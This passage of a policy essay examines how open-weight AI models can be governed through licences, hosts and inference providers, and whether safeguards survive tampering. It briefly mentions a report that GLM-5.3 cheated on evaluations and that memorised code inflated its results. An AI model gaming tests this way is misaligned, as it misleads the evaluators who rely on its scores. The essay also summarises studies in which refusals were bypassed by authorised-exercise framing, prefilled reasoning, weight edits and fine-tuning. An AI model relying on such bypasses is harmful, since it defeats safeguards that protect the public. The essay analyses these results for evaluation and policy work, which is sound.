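Hugging Face could reduce this problem. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule under which models with no stated licence would inherit one from their ancestors. Below 50 per cent enforcement, the horizon stayed at seven steps, because many families of models had no licence to inherit. They then simulated a rule that required every model to have a declared licence and treated models with untraceable terms as restricted. The horizon then averaged 8.5 steps at 50 per cent enforcement and 19.8 at 75 per cent, though individual runs at 75 per cent ranged from 8 to more than 30. This second rule would restrict some models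 whose makers may have intended no restriction, and people could still ignore the licences they see.

### What a licence can enforce

Most popular models have no use restriction to pass on. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the licences of 500 leading models and found that 61.4 per cent used permissive ones such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. About 21 per cent came with an acceptable use policy, either within the licence or, for Google's Gemma, alongside it. The Open Source Initiative's definition does not allow a licence to exclude particular fields of use, so a developer that forbids military use, for instance, cannot call its licence open source. Open-source licences also rely on copyright, and it is unclear how far copyright covers weights.

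Some developers choose not to restrict how their models are used. LLM-jp, a Japanese research group, released its LLM-jp-4 models under Apache 2.0. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), people who intend to misuse a model may ignore its licence, while responsible users have to work out what unfamiliar terms allow. Srikumar and colleagues add that restrictive terms may push users towards less restricted models that could also be less safe.

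A licence is more useful against an identifiable company with customers and assets than against an anonymous user. If a large cloud company ignored the security review that Zhipu's licence for GLM-5.3 requires, Zhipu could find the service, collect evidence and sue. An anonymous user who runs the same weights to write malware is unlikely to be sued over the licence.

Even a prominent company can use an open-weight model commercially without telling its customers. Willison (2026), in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, explains that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires very large commercial users, such as those with over 100 million monthly users, to credit the model. In *Output derivatives clause*, a mailing-list discussion of a new licence, Duan (2026) points out that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's later Kimi K2.5 without disclosing it.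 Cursor's example doesn't show that the company broke a licence.

Usually only the rights holder, or an agent it appoints, can enforce a licence, according to Srikumar and colleagues. An agreement could therefore have each developer appoint the same agent. The agent could act against inference providers that ignored the safeguards required by a developer's licence, even if the developer would rather not sue a customer. Signatories would have to pay for the agent, which would be useful only for models whose licences required such safeguards.

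### Who needs an inference provider

Duties on inference providers work only if people need those providers to run a model, which depends largely on how much memory the model needs. A computer has to hold all the weights, and engineers often compress each one to 4 bits, or half a byte. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights, so it needs at least 1.4 terabytes of memory when compressed this way.

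| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits each | Data-centre chips needed, at 80 gigabytes each | Does a typical user need a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | About 1.4 terabytes | 18 | Yes |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | About 408 gigabytes | 6 | Usually |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion (assumed) | About 15 gigabytes | 1 | No |

These are minimums, because a computer also needs memory for the text it is processing. The files can also be larger. Willison gives the size of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face as 1.56 terabytes. It is probably larger because Moonshot stored some of the weights more precisely.

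Most people would need a provider to run Kimi K3. They would usually need one for Muse Spark Open too, although Meta designed it to run on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At 4 bits per weight, the model might barely fit on one. Most households couldn't afford such machines, but a small company or a criminal group could. If Muse Glimmer has about 30 billion weights, it fits on a good personal computer.

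For the largest models, duties on providers could cover most ordinary users and make tampering less useful. If a skilled team published a version of Kimi K3 without safeguards, a novice would still need somewhere to run it, and would gain little from the team's work if inference providers refused to run such versions. The team itself would be harder to stop. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, who are most able to do without a provider.

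Someone without the hardware can also rent bare machines from a cloud company and install the weights there. The cloud company knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but it does not normally read what customers type into their own software. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a policy paper with the same title as the LessWrong post, proposes chip-level attestation, in which the chip certifies what is running on it. Cloud companies would limit the computing power available to uncertified work, and platforms could be liable for hosting uncertified models. This would give cloud companies some of the oversight that inference providers have, but it wouldn't cover machines that people already own.

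Smaller models escape these controls entirely, though they are also less capable. According to Mozilla, the best model that runs on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the leader on a general index of ability in August 2026, and the best that runs on a single server scored 10 points below. But a small model with a low overall score may still be unusually good at one dangerous task. Small models also improve, so a duty that covers a given ability this year may not cover it two years later, when a model that runs on a laptop has the same ability.

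Some organisations have good reasons to run models themselves. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run gpt-oss on classified systems isolated from outside networks, without any relationship with OpenAI. Hospitals and banks may also want to keep their data on site. An agreement that required every user to use a monitored provider would remove one of the main benefits of open weights. Srikumar and colleagues note that nobody knows how many people would choose hosted versions if they could run a model themselves.

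### Hugging Face, ModelScope and mirrors

Removing a dangerous model from circulation would begin with the hosts. Hugging Face is the most important one outside China, and ModelScope, which Alibaba runs, is a major Chinese alternative. Many developers use several hosts. Meta, for example, offers Muse Spark Open for download through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Hugging Face. All four are American companies, so one American court order could cover them all, but anyone who already had the file could upload it to a site in another country.

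Hosts have a little time to act when a model's files are large. On a 100-megabit connection, downloading Kimi K3 takes about 35 hours, and few volunteers can offer a file of that size to thousands of people. Removing it on the first day could therefore reduce its spread considerably. Removal would do little to limit the spread of a 15-gigabyte model, which takes about 20 minutes to download and fits on a cheap memory stick.

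Hosts could share digital fingerprints of files they have removed, so that a model banned from one site does not reappear on another. But a compressed copy would have a different fingerprint. Srikumar and colleagues suggest embedding an identifier in the weights, though a determined person may be able to remove it.

A shared list would also require hosts under different governments to agree on which models belong on it. American officials can't order ModelScope to remove a model, and Chinese officials have no direct power over Hugging Face. Tse and colleagues report that China's standards committee TC260 has recommended that open-source developers and communities work together on prohibited uses and security duties, so the idea of giving hosts some responsibility is not confined to the West. But a host in either country might still reject the other country's findings about domestic models.

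A host's owner can also have conflicts of interest. Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave the platform open, The Next Web reported. Nvidia sells chips, so it would have a commercial reason to keep popular models available. Because it also publishes models, rivals might suspect its motives whenever it removed one of theirs. Alibaba already has a similar conflict because it runs ModelScope and develops Qwen.

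An agreement could reduce these conflicts by having an independent office decide when hosts should remove a model, and by requiring hosts to publish each removal request and their response. The office would need both Nvidia and Alibaba to comply, even when the model was their own.

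## Whether tests and safeguards applied before release hold afterwards

Hosts and inference providers rely on the tests a developer ran before release, but the results help them only if they still apply to the versions people will run, including deliberately altered ones. A developer can try to build safeguards that survive tampering. It can also assume the safeguards will fail and measure what the model could do without them.

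### Why refusals are easy to undo

Late in training, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. By then the model has learned most of what it knows from an enormous amount of text, and refusal training changes how it responds without erasing much of that knowledge. Anyone with the weights can train the model further until it answers those requests.

OpenAI tested how further training could change gpt-oss-120b before publishing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ordinary model refused to answer a set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and so scored about zero. OpenAI then trained a copy to comply and to get better at biology, and the copy beat the human experts' score of about 20 per cent. Further training could bring refusals of unsafe requests close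 to zero without making the model noticeably worse at general science questions.

Testing only the ordinary model would have given a result of zero. Wallace and colleagues note that developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated harm by reporting how often the released version refused. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading open-weight developers were rigorously testing their models with the safeguards removed.

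### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. In tamper-resistant training, a developer simulates an attack by altering the model to bring out unwanted behaviour, then adjusts the weights so that similar alterations have less effect. The developer repeats this process many times. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one such method, TAR, and presented it as the first to withstand the rigorous attacks its inventors tried.

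TAR did less well when people other than its inventors attacked it. According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), Qi and colleagues (2024) and Che and colleagues (2025) found that TAR resisted further training poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. The first tests had overstated the safeguard's durability, because a defence can withstand the attacks its inventors chose and still fail against others. *Deep Ignorance* also reports that people could consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred steps of further training, where a step is one small adjustment to the weights.

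Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, point out that defences against harmful fine-tuning assume an attacker has to add harmful knowledge to the model, when the model often contains it already. When they tried well-known attacks that involve no further training, the attack success rate on three collections of harmful requests rose from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent.

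Defences are also hard to compare because researchers have used different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) makes comparison easier by running the same nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, though a defence that passes may still fail against other kinds.

Casper and colleagues think that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. In their view, a developer can only hope to make tampering so much work that fewer people succeed.

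### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also filter dangerous material out of its training data. An attacker then has to teach the model the missing knowledge, which should be harder than overcoming a refusal.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Their filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms linked to biological threats, using a list that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 specialist documents. About 92 per cent of documents passed this check and went straight into the training data. A small classifier could then select which of the flagged documents to remove. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded everything the first stage flagged, including many harmless documents. Filtering used less than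 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge, but much worse on questions about biology relevant to weapons. The researchers then tried to undo the filtering with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards had. They also still lacked the filtered knowledge after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful topics.

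Filtering failed when O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing knowledge. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. A user could supply the same kind of information with a search tool or a folder of papers. The researchers argue that if dangerous information is that easy to find, people could read it without the model's help. That is partly right, but a capable model might still explain papers that a novice couldn't follow. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied information together.

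O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good training data. The research dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, even though it contains only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material.

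The experiment also used small models that were weaker than others of their size, and it measured knowledge with quiz questions, which can give misleading results. Anyone who always picked the longest of the four answers would have scored 46 per cent on the original version, so the researchers built versions that were harder to guess.

Lightly filtering training data may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological material in gpt-oss's training data, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. The remaining half was probably still enough to learn from.

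More precise filters look more promising. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, which suppressed the unwanted subject equally well with less loss of useful knowledge. For models with 1.8 billion weights, the filter made training about 7,000 times less efficient on that subject. The effect grew with the computing power used for training, which is encouraging because leading models use far more. But the figure covers only the original training, and an attacker would train the model further afterwards.

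In October 2026, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* questioned whether filtering had made the *Deep Ignorance* models tamper-resistant at all. It reports that the unfiltered model, which still has the dangerous knowledge, can be made to look just as resistant with little effort. This is possible because different sets of weights can give identical answers but respond differently to further training.

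In a toy example, a model's answer depends on a number *w*, and each training step changes *w* by 1. If *w* is instead stored as 0.1 × *u*, and *u* is trained, the model's answers stay the same. But in the simplest kind of training, each step now changes *u* by only 0.1, and so changes *w* by 0.01. Retraining then takes 100 times as many steps, although the model has lost no knowledge.

A large number of training steps therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing, and a model without the knowledge may still learn it quickly by building on related things it knows. The paper concludes that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance after accounting for how the weights are arranged. Other researchers have had little time to check this. Even if it is right, a filtered model still knows less at release, which matters for the many users who will never retrain it.

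### Why hacking is harder to filter out

Moonshot filtered material about hacking out of two later stages of training for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026, and kept the general programming content. The material had got into both stages, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. One stage was mid-training, in which developers feed a model further text after the first long stage. The other was reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and earns rewards for success.

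Moonshot's new Kimi model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A similar version without the measures to curb hacking scored 90.5 per cent, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, which adds that nobody had independently verified the results. Alex Colville, who writes the newsletter *AI Under Heaven*, reports that the model's predecessor had scored only 33 per cent. Moonshot's team attributed the rise to better programming data in general. The company published the model's weights on 5 November.

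If the three scores are comparable, hacking ability would have risen by 57.5 points without the filter, which prevented 9.5 points of that rise, or about a sixth. The filter doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the filtered model was still far better at hacking than the previous model.

The score of 90.5 may be the more useful one for judging the release because it gives a rough idea of what someone might achieve by training the published model on the kind of material Moonshot left out. Moonshot's comparison does not show how much work that would take.

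Filtering works better for some dangers than others, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because it can suppress precise knowledge, such as scientific facts that appear in only a small share of documents. It seems to do less against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text or complying with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

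Hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A model that understands a program well enough to repair a flaw can often work out how to exploit it. It can also run an attack on a test system, see what went wrong and try again, whereas experiments in biology are slower and need a laboratory. Filtering out hacking thoroughly might remove much of what makes a model good at programming, and few customers would want the result. Casper and colleagues still treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit dangerous skills so closely tied to useful ones.

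Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, may be a partial counterexample. When American and British government testers gave it 41 tasks involving flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, it never ran code of its own choosing. The best comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have learned largely from the answers of Anthropic's Claude, whose safeguards block advanced hacking requests. If so, missing data did hold back K3's hacking for a while. But this explanation depends on the White House's distillation allegation being true, and K3.1 Pro's score rose steeply even though Moonshot deliberately removed hacking data.

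### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Because safeguards may fail, a developer can run a worst-case fine-tuning test before release, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, a detailed public example, Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good data and more than $1 million to spend on computing, but lacked the means to build a comparable model from scratch. To estimate what this attacker could do, OpenAI used its own best training methods on a nearly finished version of the model.

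OpenAI trained one copy for biology, teaching it to search the web, answer specialist questions and find mistakes in laboratory instructions. It trained another for hacking, using 264 challenges from security competitions in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. It compared the biology copy with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It also compared both copies with its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below the "High" level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

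| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of further training | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Slight or none |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the rest; about equal on tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit | Worse on every test |
| Compared with open-weight models | Generally the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |

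In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless OpenAI gave it hints. The hacking copy failed mostly because it managed its time badly, mishandled tools or abandoned promising approaches too soon. Moonshot's later result fits this finding. If weak general skills like these were holding back a model's hacking, improving them could make it a better hacker even without hacking data.

OpenAI concluded in a study that publishing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability people could already download, but would not substantially advance it. The study contributed to the decision to release the weights.

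OpenAI's comparison was cautious in that it probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over other open-weight models, which OpenAI hadn't given the same harmful training. But OpenAI may have underestimated what an attacker could do, because its training data were limited, its tools were basic, it didn't try adding back the biological documents it had filtered out, and most of its tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. Because small increases in risk add up, Wallace and colleagues want developers to consider a model's absolute ability as well as its marginal risk.

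A test like this is difficult for others to repeat to the same standard. Small developers may not have the money, and outside testers may not have training methods as good as the developer's. An agreement that relies on outside testers could require the developer to lend them its training software and computing power.

### What a pre-release test can certify

Tests can give stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If testers manage to train a copy of the model to give serious help with a biological weapon, they have shown that it can be done, but if they fail, a better-equipped attacker might still succeed. O'Brien and colleagues accept that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst that could happen.

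A certificate should therefore describe the attack as well as the result. For example, it could state that testers with a given dataset, certain tools and $1 million of computing power could not raise the model above an agreed level. The budget matters because the attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took 17 hours on two chips, far less computing power than OpenAI's hypothetical attacker could afford. The certificate should also say whether testers gave the model documents while it was in use, because filtering failed against this method.

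A pre-release test result becomes less reliable over time, even though the published weights never change, because people develop better training methods, collect new data and build tools that get more out of old models. Suppose the agreed limit on a test of dangerous ability is 60, and testers train a copy of the model to score 50, give or take 5. If better methods and tools add 2 points a month, the model will reach the limit in about five months, or in as little as two and a half if its true score was 55. These numbers are invented, and in practice the monthly gain would be the hardest to estimate. But a developer that can't take the weights back needs a margin below the limit, and should judge the model by the top of the estimated range.

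Testers could repeat the attack every few months using the latest methods. They could not undo the release, but they could warn hosts, inference providers and defenders if the result was worse. Tests of an old model would not cover its successor, though. The American and British results for Kimi K3 would have been a poor guide to K3.1 Pro three months later. The results were uncertain even for K3, because the testers could run only some of their evaluations and based their overall estimate on a single benchmark.

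The evidence supports different conditions for biology and hacking. In biology, an agreement could give a developer some credit for thorough filtering if testers had tried both retraining the model and supplying the missing information. For hacking, filtering and refusals have so far done too little to justify much credit. The conditions there should be based on the highest ability testers can bring out of the model, on the assumption that some users will reach it.

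## How the best open-weight model limits what other developers' restraint achieves

If some users can bring out a dangerous ability in a published model, other developers' caution achieves less. A closed developer can withhold a model from the public for a year, but this protects people only until someone publishes the weights of a model with the same ability, which attackers can then download.

### The smaller of two periods

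Suppose a closed developer finishes a model that is unusually good at hacking and gives it only to vetted defenders for T months. An equally capable open-weight model comes out L months after the closed one was ready. The restriction protects the public for whichever period is shorter:

protection = min(T, L)

If a developer restricts a model for 12 months and open-weight developers match it after four, the restriction protects the public for four months. For the other eight, the developer loses sales and honest customers go without the model, while attackers can download an equivalent. Extending the restriction to two years would not protect the public any longer, but if open-weight developers took three months longer to catch up, the public would get three more months of protection.

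The developer has to choose the length of its restriction (T) without knowing the lag (L), which lowers the expected benefit. Suppose the lag is equally likely to be two months or ten, averaging six. A six-month restriction then gives two months of protection if the lag is short and six if it is long, an average of only four.

The formula also assumes that the closed model, once on general sale, is as easy to misuse as the open one. If the closed developer's filters work well, an early launch does less harm, so delaying it prevents less harm.

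### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, recently estimated that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months on average, according to Mozilla. Mozilla's own recent estimate, based on how long a task each kind of model can complete, is 4.4 months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months before it. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured open-weight models as six to ten months behind closed ones. A 12-month restriction on hacking ability would therefore have given six to ten months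 of protection in 2025, but only four to seven by mid-2026.

In September, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American models at hacking. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that some of those models were available only to vetted users. GLM-5.3 may therefore have been less than four months behind the best hacking model available to most people.

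### Three tests of GLM-5.3

Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview shows how an open-weight model can make another developer's restraint less effective. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the model only to trusted defenders because it could write complete, sophisticated attacks without help. About five months later, Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, after the short staged release described above. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), Anthropic's account of its tests, reports that models with such capabilities "have now arrived."

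Japan's AI Safety Institute and the security company Irregular also tested GLM-5.3. Both published their results in October.

| Tester and test | GLM-5.3 | Closed model | Other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ExploitBench | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 | Not reported here |
| Anthropic, its own benchmark | 4 per cent | Mythos: 6 per cent | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 0 |
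| Japan's institute, ExploitBench | 8.34 points out of 16 | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.22 | GLM-5.2: 3.37 |
| Irregular, CyScenarioBench | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different set | All weaker than GLM-5.3 |

ExploitBench is the set of 41 Chrome tasks that British and American testers gave Kimi K3. In each task, the model is given a known flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and has to produce a working attack. Anthropic probably made ten attempts at each task, or 410 in all, and a difference of six successes could easily be chance. On Anthropic's other benchmark, a model has to take control of which instructions a program runs next. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives the scores for Mythos and the rival open-weight models, but the two leaders succeeded on only 4 and 6 per cent of the 100 tasks, which is too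 few to rank them.

In one session with Anthropic's researchers, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. Kumari reports that this took less than an hour of a researcher's attention, spread over a day. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash built an attack from two publicly known flaws with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, at a cost of $20.40.

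GLM-5.3 refused direct malicious requests. When Anthropic described the same requests as authorised security exercises, the model complied 64 per cent of the time. That rose to 92 per cent when the researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning for it, and to 100 per cent when they altered the weights to remove its refusals. These techniques did not work on Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on, and outsiders cannot alter those models' weights because they do not have access to them.

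Anthropic has an interest here because it competes with Zhipu and supports government testing. Outsiders cannot check its private benchmark or repeat its sessions exactly. However, ExploitBench comes from Carnegie Mellon University. The Japanese institute, which has no model to sell, also found that GLM-5.3 could write complete attacks.

The Japanese test nearly gave the opposite result. GLM-5.3 first scored 0.61 points, well below its predecessor, because it never submitted anything to the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings that affected how the software handled the model's reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34. GLM-5.3 then reached the most advanced stage in eight tasks, compared with one for Opus 4.8, according to the Japanese news account *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A developer that relied on the first run would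 have badly overestimated the lag.

Irregular tested the official version of GLM-5.3's weights on longer operations. In each scenario, the model had to plan an attack on a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. It completed three scenarios at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the results followed a progression Irregular first saw in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. By that measure, GLM-5.3 was roughly nine months behind closed models on long attacks, a much longer lag than on writing a single attack.

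Irregular is a security company, so alarming findings may bring it business, but it also published reasons to be careful about its results. In separate tests of whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws planted in open-source code, memorised code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot what has changed without being good at finding flaws in unfamiliar programs. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so the problem affects both sides of the comparison.

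None of these tests shows that GLM-5.3 can break into a well-defended company. ExploitBench runs V8 without Chrome's other protections, and the flaws it uses are public, so a model's training data may have included them.

### How quickly the limit can move

Kimi K3 never completed an attack on ExploitBench in July, so a closed developer might reasonably have expected several months to pass before people could download a model that could. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 about three weeks later.

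Zhipu says further training of the same base model raised the ExploitBench score from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Part of that training was practice at hacking tasks in controlled environments, Axios reports. The leading closed models had also improved by then. In Zhipu's comparison, Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0 per cent, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

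Moonshot filtered some hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing the model on 5 November. Colville reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, gave it the highest score of any open-weight model on its hacking benchmarks and found that it refused no questions on safety grounds. On one important benchmark, it came within three points of Mythos 5, which Anthropic's customers had been using in June. If that benchmark is representative, the lag was again about five months.

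### What safety frameworks say about other models

Developers' safety frameworks differ in how much a rival's release can matter. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects the wording of twelve frameworks as of December 2025. The table gives the biological thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Meta's general rule.

| Developer | Wording of the threshold | What the model is compared with |
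|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | "additional expected harm at severe scale", with a baseline in brackets | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic | "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | Nothing stated in the threshold |
| Meta | "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Other ways of carrying it out |

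OpenAI and Google DeepMind use fixed baselines. If Moonshot publishes a model that can help a novice make a known pathogen, OpenAI's next model with the same ability still crosses the threshold, because nobody had such a tool in 2021, OpenAI's baseline year. On a strict reading of Meta's rule, however, a Meta model cannot "uniquely enable" an attack that people could already carry out with another company's weights, so Meta may publish more as other open-weight models become more capable. But Meta defines its lower risk levels by how much help a model gives, which leaves some room for caution.

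A developer can also keep a threshold fixed but relax what it must do when a model crosses it. OpenAI has a clause that allows this if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. GLM-5.3 looks like a release that could trigger such a clause.

These provisions exist for a sensible reason. If attackers can download a model with a given ability, blocking that ability on a closed service mainly affects people who obey the rules, as Hugging Face's investigators found in July. A developer that kept every restriction regardless of what others had published would annoy its customers and protect few people.

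### How marginal risk can lower standards

If every developer judges its own release by what others have already released, standards can fall without anyone deciding to lower them. Suppose a test scores models' dangerous abilities from 0 to 100, and people can already download a model that scores 40. Two developers each consider an increase of five points acceptable. One publishes weights that score 45. The other then removes the safeguards from a model that scores 50, since this adds only five points. The first then publishes weights that score 55. After six such releases, people can use a model that scores 70. Each release was within the developers' five-point limit, although both would have refused to go from 40 to 70 at once.

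Moonshot defended K3.1 Pro in much this way. It pointed out that the model did not advance the state of the art in AI hacking, since Mythos 5 scored higher, and said it wanted defenders to have this capability "rather than concentrating it in a few proprietary systems", as Colville quotes it. But Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos models, so the release should be judged against GLM-5.3, the strongest hacking model people could already download. K3.1 Pro was apparently stronger, so it added some risk.

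Marginal risk is also hard to measure by ability alone, because a new model may be no better than existing ones and still be cheaper, smaller or easier to retrain. GLM-5.3 Flash matters because it built a working attack at a price almost anyone could pay. Small risks add up even when each estimate is right. If each of ten releases independently adds a 1 per cent chance of a serious incident in a given year, the chance of at least one is about 10 per cent.

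A fixed baseline avoids the ratchet because it counts every increase since the starting date. But it becomes a poor guide to individual decisions over time. By 2026 almost any good model is far more useful than the tools of 2021, and refusing to publish one that is weaker than existing weights protects nobody. An agreement could combine both measures by letting developers compare a model with what people can already download, but capping the total increase that signatories may allow in a year. In the example above, a cap of ten points would have stopped the third release. The signatories would need a common test to apply the cap and a way to decide who gets to use the allowance.

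### What restraint still achieves

The formula treats ability as a single quantity, but open-weight models lag by different amounts in different fields. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like a closed model from December 2025 overall and like one from February 2026 at hacking. It was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind at hacking. Mozilla found that open models matched closed ones at designing web pages but lagged in professional work that requires expert knowledge.

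None of these estimates gives a lag for biological weapons, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. A closed developer that withholds dangerous biological help may be protecting the public for much longer than four months. The safeguards on open-weight models are less reassuring, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with.

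Even within hacking, the lag depends on the task. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success, though defenders of a real network might notice the failed attempts.

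Cost and skill could also delay the harm after an open model catches up, but cost is a weaker barrier than it may seem. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $6.12 for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for the closed Opus 4.6. Those prices are for the developers' own services, and people who want to avoid monitoring have to find their own hardware. Tom's Hardware points out that an altered copy of GLM-5.3 needs enormous computing power to run well. Some attackers have got around this by installing open-weight models on cloud machines they had broken into, according to the Japanese institute's report. Skill probably matters more, because researchers with years of experience guided Anthropic's most impressive demonstrations. The practical lag may be longer than the measured one for a criminal without that experience.

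Restraint can also be less useful than the formula suggests because alternatives already exist. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the bugs Mythos finds without using such a model. The security company Aisle claimed that its own system outperformed Mythos in several tests, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. For the bugs that researchers can find without such a model, the lag may have been close to zero from the beginning.

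Four months can still be valuable if defenders use them. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, and Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving Mythos Preview to defenders, found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 came out. Someone then has to write a repair for each flaw, and users have to install it. If the owners of vulnerable systems can fix a quarter of the serious flaws each month, they can fix all of them in four months. If they fix a tenth each month, three-fifths remain when the open model arrives. A closed developer can therefore achieve more by helping defenders make repairs during a short restriction than by extending the restriction after an open model has caught up.

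### When closed models help open ones catch up

So far, the lag has been independent of what the closed developer does, but distillation can connect the two. If a closed developer sells access to its best model, open-weight developers may train on the model's answers and catch up sooner.

At one extreme, open-weight developers can't begin to catch up until the closed model goes on general sale, and then take four months to do so. A 12-month restriction would then delay the open model from month 4 to month 16 and protect the public for the full 12 months. At the other, open-weight developers make all their progress independently, so the open model arrives in month 4 whatever the closed developer does, and the original formula holds.

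There is little evidence on which case is closer to the truth. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) presents this only as a claim, and Zhipu did not respond to a request for comment. The White House made a similar allegation about Kimi K3.

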